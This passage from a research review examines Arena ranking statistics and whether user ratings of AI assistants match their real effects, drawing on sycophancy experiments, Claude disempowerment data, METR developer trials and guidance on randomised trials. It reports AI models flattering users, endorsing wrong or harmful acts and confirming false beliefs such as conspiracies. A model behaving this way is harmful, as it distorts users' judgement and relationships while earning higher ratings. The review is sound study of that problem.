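| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
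|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 | 200 | 260 |
| 70% | 147 | 49 | 66 |

Arena can compare two models through direct votes between them or through their battles against other models. The indirect comparison takes more votes because both scores contain random error. If the opponents' strengths are known exactly and are close to those of the two models, detecting a 14-point gap with 80% power takes about 9,800 votes for each model. After the minimum of 1,000 votes, a 95% confidence interval for a single score extends about 22 points in either direction.

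*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the 90% version of this formula to argue that many human evaluations are too small. Its abstract says most comparisons have small margins, but the margins in its Arena data look larger. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, only 17.6% had a win rate within 10 points of 50%. The median pair had a win rate of about 82%, which 26 votes are enough to detect.

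These pairs may not be typical. Lee believes that comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. On a platform for comparing code, 41% of pairs were within 10 points. Close pairs also matter most to anyone choosing between leading models. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Huang and colleagues found that removing a handful of votes could change which model ranked first.

Lee also asks whether an evaluator could compare two models with fewer votes by concentrating on the prompts that best distinguish them. This helps if a few types of prompt account for most of the difference between the models. If many types each account for a little of it, as is usual on Arena, no method of choosing among them does substantially better than sampling them in their normal proportions.

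When a comparison finds no winner, the models may be equally good or the evaluator may have collected too few votes. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 trial votes. If 56% is the true rate, confirming the lead with 90% power would take about 730 votes. But with 50 votes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 70%, so the estimate of 730 votes is very rough.

### Ranks depend on who votes

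More votes from the same crowd can't show what other people would prefer. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and balanced the sample by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The researchers work at Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for such studies. Participants sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then chose a winner. The researchers used this method, called HUMAINE, to rank 28 models.

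A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Some of this movement must be random. Each demographic group in each country supplied around 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons, an average of about 130 to 190 per model, and many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But chance would also shift ranks between political and ethnic groups, so the larger shifts between age groups probably reflect some real difference in taste. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall win was more robust. It came first on all five questions participants answered about the models, with an estimated 95.6% chance of being the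 best overall.

Participants called only 10% of comparisons a tie when they picked an overall winner, but 65% when they judged trust, ethics and safety. The models may have behaved equally well, or the conversations, with a median length of six turns, may have given participants little chance to see a difference. Either way, a model can win overall even when participants saw no difference in trustworthiness in most comparisons.

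### Voters' standards change

The same voters can also become harder to please. Chen and colleagues studied Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. In the 14 pairs with many votes from both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

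Returning voters became harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. The trend persisted after the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. They suggest that better models had raised people's expectations. But the data didn't show which other AI systems people had used. It also didn't include the prompts themselves, so people may also have asked harder questions in ways the controls missed. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws.

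Choices between the two models were more stable. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, although it had fallen during the first months of the data, when there were few votes. Rising standards therefore affect ranks less than they affect satisfaction scores.

Ratings depend partly on how the scoring method treats "both are bad" votes. For their own ratings, Chen and colleagues counted each one as half a win for both models. Suppose the stronger model always wins 66.5% of the votes that pick a winner, but the share of such votes falls from 70% to 56%, about as much as it fell in 2024. Under this rule, the model's measured lead shrinks from 82 Elo points to 65.

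The researchers also corrected for rising standards. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A platform can use this method if it keeps some old models in circulation.

### Large and small leads

A model with a 150-point lead wins about 70% of battles, and random error or lucky selection among private variants is unlikely to explain a lead that large. A model with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4%, and detecting that lead takes around 9,500 direct votes. A small change in the mix of voters or in the correction for response length could reverse the 10-point lead.

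Even a large lead on Arena mainly shows which model a self-selected group of people liked better, usually after one exchange, during the months they voted. Such a lead is useful to a developer choosing a default model for casual questions from a similar public. It is less useful to a company whose staff will spend weeks on projects with a model, because Arena's voters judged answers without seeing how well such work turned out.

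## Do ratings agree with what an assistant does for its users?

A few studies measured both how people felt about an AI assistant and how it affected them, or at least signs of its effects. In experiments on personal conflicts, people gave higher ratings to an assistant that made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. In a trial, software developers believed that AI tools were saving them time when the tools were slowing them down. Ratings seem to match results better when users can see a bad result for themselves, but there is less evidence for this.

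### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this question most directly. Earlier studies mostly looked for models that agreed with a false claim, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng and colleagues used a wider definition of sycophancy that includes approving of the user's behaviour. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the model disagrees with what the user wrote but still flatters them.

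The researchers first measured how often 11 models from seven developers approved of what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) describes a post about someone who left rubbish in a park that had no bins. Forum users said the person should have taken it home, but models said, in effect, that the person had done their best.

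According to the paper's abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports this as a relative figure, "49 percent more likely", but the detailed results only make sense in percentage points. On the general requests, people approved in 39% of cases and the models' average was 48 higher. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at 58%, while 48 points would put them at 87%. Infobae's *Por qué la IA complaciente afecta cómo resolvemos desacuerdos* (2026) reports that people approved in about 40% of cases and most models in over 80%, which fits percentage points. On the Reddit posts, the models approved in 51% of cases and the forum in none, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The models also approved of 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts. The average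 of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, which matches the abstract's figure.

On ordinary requests for advice, the models approved of people's actions more than twice as often as other people did, not counting answers that neither approved nor disapproved.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either backed their behaviour or, like the forum, said they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight turns. The sycophantic model approved about as often as commercial models do without special instructions.

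The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed people's answers, in points on scales from 1 to 7:

| What participants reported | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
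| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

With the sycophantic version, people discussing their own conflicts were 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to make amends, and they rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. A developer who compared the two versions by user ratings, as OpenAI did before it launched the flattering GPT-4o, would have picked the sycophantic one.

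Ratings also changed when the effect on people's judgement did not. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although a model had written all the replies. Participants who believed a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points more, but sycophancy influenced both groups' views of the conflict about equally. In the first experiment, a warm, human-like tone also made no significant difference to people's judgement.

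Users may miss the problem partly because it lies in what a reply leaves out. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and participants frequently called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports a similar finding by Steve Rathje and colleagues, whose participants discussed gun control with chatbots and, in a second experiment, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme and more certain opinions, yet people saw these chatbots as unbiased. Asking participants whether the chatbots were fair would therefore not have revealed the effect.

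### How much Cheng's experiments show about harm

Cheng and colleagues mostly measured intentions and did not follow participants to see who later apologised. Their closest measure of conduct was an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After non-sycophantic replies, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. Writing an apology takes more commitment than choosing a number on a scale, but writing one for a researcher is still easier than delivering it to the other person.

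The experiments also had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often read a neutral reply as approval. They instead compared sycophantic replies with critical ones. The results therefore show the difference in people's conviction between the two, but not how much the sycophantic replies raised it or the critical ones lowered it.

It is also unclear how many people in the third experiment were wrong about their own conflict. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had already judged the behaviour to be wrong, so participants who became more convinced they were right were more mistaken by the crowd's standards. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case approving responses did them no harm. The third experiment is good evidence that approval sways people, but weaker evidence of how often it leaves them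 worse off.

Each participant used only one kind of model, so the paper's claim that people "preferred" sycophantic AI means that the group using it gave higher scores than the group using the other model. Developers also compare two versions of a product on separate groups of users. The result doesn't show which reply people would choose if they saw both side by side and could notice that only one mentioned the other person's feelings.

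### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, whose finding about thumbs ratings is described earlier, studied ordinary use of Claude. They call a person disempowered when the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It could push them to put economic needs first when they care more about nature. Or it could write them a public comment that doesn't express their position.

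A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, or what they did after closing the chat. The researchers therefore looked for the *potential* for disempowerment, of three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance because the model confirms that they have uncovered a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user hands moral judgements to the model, for instance by asking whether they are a good person.
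- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for instance by having the model write every message to a romantic partner.

The sample contained 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's grade. This is a fairly loose standard for a four-level scale, because a "moderate" grade meets it even when the human chose "severe".

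Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe types, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It usually arose when the assistant approved of something the user already believed, and seldom because the assistant made something up. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

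To compare these patterns with ratings, Sharma and colleagues graded a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases, counted together, had a higher share of thumbs up for all three kinds of potential.

Some transcripts also contained signs that the potential had become real. Some users said they had cut someone off or confronted a supposed conspirator because of a belief Claude had endorsed. Most still held the belief, and conversations with signs of such false beliefs also received more thumbs up than average. Other users had sent a message Claude drafted and came back to say that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that users had acted or made value judgements against their own values received far fewer thumbs up than average.

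These low ratings do not establish that people correct their ratings once they have seen the consequences, because they are partly a product of how the researchers found the cases. The researchers often recognised the cases by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just told Claude that they regret taking its advice is unlikely to press thumbs up. People who regretted a message and never returned to say so would not appear among the cases. In the main sample, signs of false beliefs turned up in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and signs of actions against the user's values in 0.018% (roughly 270). Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably too low.

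### Why the thumbs ratings can't show cause

Users rated whole conversations, so the higher ratings do not prove that they liked the disempowering parts. A thumbs up may reflect gratitude for a patient listener, useful information earlier in the conversation, or a habit of rating everything kindly. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply, and the people who rate conversations are a self-selected group.

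Flagged conversations could get higher ratings than others even if the replies made no difference to anyone's rating. Suppose people who come for comfort press thumbs up 80% of the time, whatever Claude writes, and everyone else does so 60% of the time. If comfort-seekers account for 70% of flagged conversations and 20% of the others, the flagged ones will get 74% thumbs up and the others 64%. Sharma and colleagues found that flagged conversations were rated higher in every subject area, so the mix of subjects probably isn't the explanation. But people who ask about the same subject, such as relationships, may still want very different things, and that could explain the gap.

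Cheng and colleagues' experiments help fill this gap because the replies differed by design between the two conditions. They show that approval can itself raise ratings. But they covered a much narrower range of conversations, and we can't tell from them how much of the difference in Claude's ratings comes from the same cause.

Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's own reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and used the reward model to choose from up to 32 answers to each. Increasing the number of answers barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. This reward model lacked the strong preference for such replies that the raw thumbs ratings might suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. The researchers add that the ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to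 defer to someone else, and ratings can't settle whether an assistant should respect that wish, which is a question about values.

### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

An assistant that disagrees may be less pleasant to talk to but make people think harder. Braden Hall and William Hart tested this in a 2026 experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Jason Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026; roughly, "It's people who choose the AI that agrees with them") describes the results. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged those views, and one was a popular model with its ordinary settings.

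People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again than people who talked to the challenging one. But the second group felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thoughts in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement.

The researchers observed the length and depth of participants' replies and took them as signs of mental effort, but they relied on participants' own reports of learning. Jason Lee writes in his summary that people who talked to the challenging chatbot learned more, when the evidence is only that they felt they had. Testing whether they did would require checking what they understood afterwards, or whether they handled the relationship any better.

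Longer replies from users also don't necessarily show that they reconsidered their opinions. A chatbot that questions those opinions gives users more to answer, and they may use some of the extra words to defend what they already thought. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared two chatbots meant to help instructors improve their teaching. Instructors wrote an average of 179 words to a Socratic chatbot, which mainly asked questions, and 107 to a narrative one, which gave much longer answers. The study attributes the difference to the Socratic chatbot's question-and-answer design.

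Instructors were also more likely to credit the Socratic chatbot with teaching them something, but many of them preferred the other one. The chatbot they preferred matched the one they credited with their learning in only 39% of cases. They described the choice as between efficiency and depth, and some liked a broad range of strategies that they could scan quickly. Asking the same people which chatbot they preferred and which taught them more can therefore produce different winners, even before anyone has tested what they learned.

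### Developers who felt faster

Users can be wrong about whether an assistant helped them, even when asked directly about the result rather than whether they liked it. In a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

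The developers were professionals working on projects they knew well, and the question had a definite answer. But each developer did a given task only once, with AI or without it, and had to imagine how long the other way would have taken. Typing less may also make work feel faster, even if the time saved goes into writing prompts and checking the model's code.

The developers misjudged their speed, but that doesn't show they were wrong to like the tools. A developer might reasonably accept a task that takes 11 minutes longer if the work is less tiring or the code is better documented.

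The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much today's tools save. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, the estimates pointed towards a saving:

| Experiment | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| February–June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
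| From August 2025 | Ten of the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put people off, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took.

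Holding back tasks in this way can hide a large time saving. For example, if 100 tasks each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but doesn't speed up the rest, it saves 20% overall. If developers hold back 30 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will measure a saving of only about 7% on the remaining 70.

METR believes that developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than those in its first trial, and that its new estimates are likely too low. It also says the data are only very weak evidence of the size of the change. Bowley criticises posts that reported the follow-up study as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The developers may now be right that AI makes them faster, but METR still considers the developers' estimates of the gain potentially quite unreliable.

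Refusing to work without a tool is a stronger sign of approval than a thumbs up, but it doesn't prove that the tool benefits the user. The same goes for heavy use, which OpenAI had counted in favour of its flattering version of GPT-4o. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, found that participants who chose to use a chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes on measures such as loneliness and emotional dependence. Those who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more emotionally dependent on it.

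These links don't show that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more often. The trial assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but they chose how much to use the chatbot. The assigned conditions had no significant effects. Still, a company that measures success by time spent with its chatbot could be counting some of its worst-off users as its most satisfied.

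### When ratings and results agree

What users felt sometimes agreed with what researchers measured. In Hall and Hart's experiment, the group that felt it had learned more also wrote longer and more thoughtful replies. Users who came to regret a message written by Claude gave those conversations low ratings, even allowing for how the researchers found them. If METR is right about the tools of early 2026, developers who think AI saves them time are now correct that it does, though not necessarily about how much.

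Whether ratings agree with an assistant's effects on users seems to depend more on what users can observe before they give a rating than on the subject of the conversation. Flagged conversations with Claude got better ratings than average in every area, and METR's developers misjudged their speed in software, where a program can check much of the work. A developer can see that a program crashes, and someone who sends a badly judged message may find out within minutes. Both can recognise that something went wrong without knowing what would have happened with a different assistant.

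Other results depend on facts that the user doesn't have. People asking about a quarrel know only their own side of it. A learner can't tell at the end of a lesson how much they will remember next month, and a developer who finishes a task with AI doesn't know how long it would have taken without it. A user can also be right about one result of a task and wrong about another. METR's developers, for example, were better placed to judge whether their code worked than whether AI had saved them time.

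Users may also give a helpful answer a low rating when it is unwelcome. A person who asks why a program crashes is usually glad to learn that they made a mistake, because they can fix it and move on, so they have a reason to rate the answer highly. A person who has fallen out with a friend may not enjoy hearing that they owe an apology. Hearing it may hurt their pride immediately, while any benefit to the friendship comes after they have rated the answer.

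This explanation fits the studies, but none of them tested it by giving the same people both kinds of task. The evidence also comes disproportionately from cases where ratings would be expected to mislead, because Cheng and colleagues, and Hall and Hart, deliberately built chatbots that differed in how much they agreed with users. Two ordinary models may differ far more in how often they are wrong or fail to follow instructions than in how agreeable they are, and users can notice many of those failures. The experiment by Morabito and colleagues, in which people worked with ordinary models, was too small and noisy to be conclusive. Ratings may pick the more useful of two ordinary models most of the time and fail mainly when one of them is unusually agreeable.

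## How can effects on users be measured?

To find out whether the better-liked of two models is also the more useful one, researchers have to measure what happens to the people who use each of them. This is outcome evaluation, which means judging a model by what changes for its users. A model's effect on a user is the difference between that user's outcome with the model and the outcome the same user would have had with another model, or with none. For user $i$ and models A and B:

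$$\tau_i = Y_i(A) - Y_i(B)$$

Here $Y_i(A)$ is the user's outcome with model A, such as an exam score, and $Y_i(B)$ is the outcome with model B.

Nobody can observe both. If a student revises with A, the score she would have got after revising with B remains unknown. Having her revise again with B wouldn't help, because she would start with what she had learned from A. Researchers can still estimate the average effect across many people. Suppose we could somehow see both scores for four students:

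| Student | Score with A | Score with B | Effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 90 | 85 | +5 |
| Ben | 80 | 75 | +5 |
| Carla | 60 | 65 | −5 |
| Dev | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| Average | 70 | 67.5 | +2.5 |

If the students choose for themselves and the two strongest pick A, the A group will average 85 and the B group 55. Most of that 30-point gap comes from who chose which model. If two students are instead randomly assigned to each model, there are six equally likely splits. The gap can still range from −25 to +30, but its average across the six splits is 2.5, the true average effect. With thousands of students, almost every split would give a gap close to the true average effect. An experiment that assigns people at random like this is called a randomised controlled trial.

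The average result can be good even when some individuals are harmed. Carla does worse with A, but a real trial would record only one of her scores, so nobody could tell that A was worse for her.

### Designing a trial

A randomized controlled trial can test whether a developer's new assistant helps more people complete a tax return correctly than its current one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for such trials, adapted from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance or were running them in mid-2025. The paper describes the practical problems these people met.

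The developer first decides which users the result should apply to, then recruits people like them, which can be expensive. One of Paskov's interviewees wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time cost too much. Participants' experience with AI also affects the result, since a beginner may gain little from an assistant that would help the same person six months later. The guidelines recommend measuring this experience, and people's skill at the task, before assigning them to the arms of the trial. In trials with fewer than 500 people, researchers should also randomise within groups of similar participants, so that most of the experienced ones don't end up in one arm by chance.

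The developer then chooses whether to compare the new assistant with the old one, a search engine, a human adviser or no help at all, and each comparison measures a different effect. A programmer without GitHub Copilot, for example, still has ordinary autocomplete, so the comparison measures what Copilot adds to autocomplete. The two groups should see the same interface apart from the assistant, because otherwise a clearer form could produce the improvement.

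Participants will know whether they have an AI assistant, and those denied one may give up more easily or work harder to prove they don't need it. But when both groups get an assistant, the developer can hide which model each group is using. This reduces the influence of expectations that Morabito and colleagues found. The people who check the tax returns can also work without knowing which group each return came from.

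The developer should name one main outcome, here a correct return, and register it publicly before collecting data. A researcher who tests 12 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 46% chance of at least one false positive. Under the guidelines, researchers should also record possible harms, such as over-reliance or loss of skill, in both groups.

When to measure depends on the question. Checking users' tax returns straight away shows whether the assistant helped with this year's taxes. To find out whether users learned anything, the developer would have to test them later without the assistant, perhaps on next year's return.

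The main analysis, called intention-to-treat, compares everyone assigned to one assistant with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they used it as intended. This preserves the balance that random assignment created. Comparing only the people who followed instructions could make the groups differ in motivation or skill.

### What can go wrong during a trial

People may drop out for reasons connected to the assistant they were given. Suppose the two assistants are equally good, and 60 of 100 people in each group would complete a correct return. If 20 of the 40 people who would have failed with the old assistant leave the study, 60 of the remaining 80 succeed, or 75%, and the new assistant looks 15 points worse. (The guidelines include a similar example, in which struggling members of the control group leave, but wrongly conclude that this exaggerates the benefit of AI.) Counting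 people who leave without a finished return as failures would correct the comparison in this example. When the outcome is an exam score, there is no obvious score to assign to people who leave, so researchers can report how the result changes under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about the missing scores.

Early results can also be misleading. People may try harder for the first few days because the tool is new, or do badly because they haven't learned to use it. A longer trial can distinguish these early effects from lasting ones, but it gives people more time to use other tools.

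Keeping the control group away from AI is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that search engines now include AI and participants may use commercial chatbots outside the test sessions. Participants who know each other can also pass on what an assistant told them. Researchers can provide restricted laptops, block websites and monitor use. At the end, they can also let participants admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

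Some of Paskov's interviewees would exclude participants who use the new assistant despite being assigned to the group without it. But these people may differ from those who follow the rules, so excluding them can bias the comparison. Suppose 80% of the group assigned the new assistant use it, and 10% of the other group do too. If using it raises a person's chance of success by five percentage points, the groups' success rates will differ by 70% of that, or 3.5 points. Dividing 3.5 by 0.7 gives the original five points, provided that assignment affects people only through their use of the assistant and that the effect is the same for everyone. If effects differ, the calculation gives the average effect for people whose assignment determined whether they used it.

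When classmates or colleagues are likely to share answers, researchers can assign whole classes or teams rather than individuals. This requires more people, because members of a class tend to resemble each other. With $m$ people per class and a correlation of $\rho$ between classmates' outcomes, the required sample grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 3.4 times as many people.

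The model can also change. During the planning of one study, an interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. A trial can still measure the effect of access to a changing service if an update reaches everyone at the same time, but if only some participants receive it, the comparison between groups is no longer the one the researchers intended. Developers can prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends.

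A trial's results can go out of date even if it tests a single fixed version of a model. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July, so a six-month trial of GPT-5.5 would have ended after its successor came out. Testing GPT-5.6 would require new participants, whereas a developer can rerun an automatic benchmark in an afternoon.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 60% of people succeed with the old assistant and 65% with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the trial needs this many people in each arm:

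$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.60$ and $p_2 = 0.65$, this is 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 people per arm and 2,940 in total. For new claims, the guidelines recommend a stricter threshold of a 0.5% risk of a false positive, which raises the number to about 2,490 per arm. They allow a looser threshold for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per arm, so the developer might still be able to use 1,470 per arm.

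| Success with the old assistant → the new one | People per arm, 5% risk | People per arm, 0.5% risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60% → 62% | 9,330 | 15,830 |
| 60% → 65% | 1,470 | 2,490 |
| 60% → 70% | 350 | 600 |
| 60% → 80% | 80 | 130 |

The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three of the 16 had more than 1,000. A trial with 55 people in each arm has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to about 83%. A trial of that size may be enough to show that having an assistant is better than having none, but two leading models are unlikely to differ that much on ordinary tasks.

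Paying 2,940 participants $12 each for an hour of work costs about $35,000. At $150 an hour, the rate METR first paid its software developers, the same hour of work would cost about $440,000, and a seven-hour task like those in GDPval would cost $3.1 million. These figures exclude recruitment and grading.

Measuring people's skill before a trial can reduce the number of participants it needs. If scores before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score removes about half the variance in the later one ($0.7^2 = 0.49$), so the trial needs about half as many people. But testing whether an assistant helps beginners more than experts takes roughly four times the sample needed to test for an overall effect, according to the guidelines' estimate.

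*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded, after a trial of its protocol, that formal hypothesis testing made no sense for studies of this kind and that a rich description of how AI changes people's work would be more useful. That is a sensible aim for a small laboratory study, where watching a few people closely may reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. But such a description doesn't help a developer decide which of two similar models leaves more users with a correct tax return.

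### Scoring people and AI together

Most benchmarks test a model working alone, and many compare it with a person working alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar proposal to replace the convention that AI has solved a problem once a system working alone outperforms people. They argue that this convention steers developers towards replacing workers and gives models little credit for asking good questions, admitting uncertainty or helping people learn.

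The model that is most accurate alone may not give the best results when a person uses it. Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, but the user can't predict its mistakes and accepts them all. Model B answers 85 correctly, but its 15 mistakes are all on a type of question that the user has learned to answer without it, and the user gets 12 of those right. The team of user and model scores 90 with A and 97 with B. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 study led by Gagan Bansal that found this kind of conflict between a model's accuracy and the team's performance.

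One proposal for evaluating a person and an AI working as a team uses three sets of measures. The first covers the quality and speed of the team's work. The second covers effects on the person, including how much they learn, how much mental effort the work takes, and whether they rely on the AI only when they should. The third covers how well the two work together, for instance how quickly they recover from a misunderstanding.

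A team of a person and a model may score well because the person is skilled. To measure the model's effect on the score, researchers need to assign people to models at random. They also need to include people working alone if they want to know what AI adds.

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that can score AI working alone or with a person. The researchers, who work at the online freelance marketplace Upwork, took 322 jobs that clients had paid for. Freelancers wrote five to 20 criteria for each job and graded the submitted work against them. The jobs were deliberately simple, and the grades show whether the work met the criteria, not whether it helped the client. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own evaluations were still in preparation, according to *AI Centaur Benchmarks*, an undated project page from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

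An obvious objection to testing models with real users is cost. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share testing platforms, hire companies that recruit participants, as medical trials do, and use simulated people for early work. They would keep benchmarks that test the model alone for quick screening, and save tests with real participants mainly for systems close to release. They also cite Arena as proof that crowdsourced evaluation can work on a large scale, but Arena is weaker evidence for tests like these because its voters only have to read two answers, not finish a task.

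Other critics might say that this isn't core AI research, or that the field of human–computer interaction already has the necessary methods. Kulveit and colleagues answer the first objection by pointing to hard technical problems in building a good partner, such as explaining an answer in a way the person can use. On the second, they accept that human–computer interaction has tested ways to measure trust and mental effort, but these rely on surveys or trained observers, which are impractical for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote entries. A leaderboard would need signals that a computer can extract from activity logs, and researchers would first have to show that those signals measure what they are supposed to. This is a good reason for new research, but it also means that team evaluation can't yet be automated for a leaderboard.

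### Experiments inside a product

A company that already has users can run a trial without recruiting anyone. It can generate answers from two models, show each user one answer at random, and record what happens next. It never learns how the same user would have fared with the other answer, but with many users it can compare the average outcomes of the two groups.

Even a single model produces something like an experiment, because it samples its words partly at random. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, call each answer a "micro experiment" with one participant. Suppose a developer wants to know whether including facts makes people more likely to continue a conversation. Simply comparing answers with and without facts would be misleading, because homework questions get answers with more facts than relationship questions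 do, and they also come from more persistent users.

Athey and colleagues propose that the developer also log another answer that the model could have given to the same prompt, and how probable it was relative to the one shown. If one answer contains facts and the other doesn't, which kind the user saw was random. Averaging over many such pairs, weighted by their probabilities, gives the effect of factual answers without the developer needing to know anything about the users. Generating the extra answer roughly doubles the compute, but the developer can do it later for a sample of prompts.

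This method estimates the effect of factual answers as the model writes them. If those answers are also longer, the estimate includes the effect of the extra length. The method works better for outcomes that soon follow an answer than for outcomes such as learning, which depend on many conversations.

Companies also release products in stages, because they can't always serve everyone at once. One of Paskov's interviewees saw this as a missed opportunity for researchers to compare people who got early access with those still waiting. The comparison is fair if the order depends on something like server capacity, but not if the most eager customers go first.

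Random assignment doesn't make up for measuring the wrong thing, as OpenAI's A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o showed.

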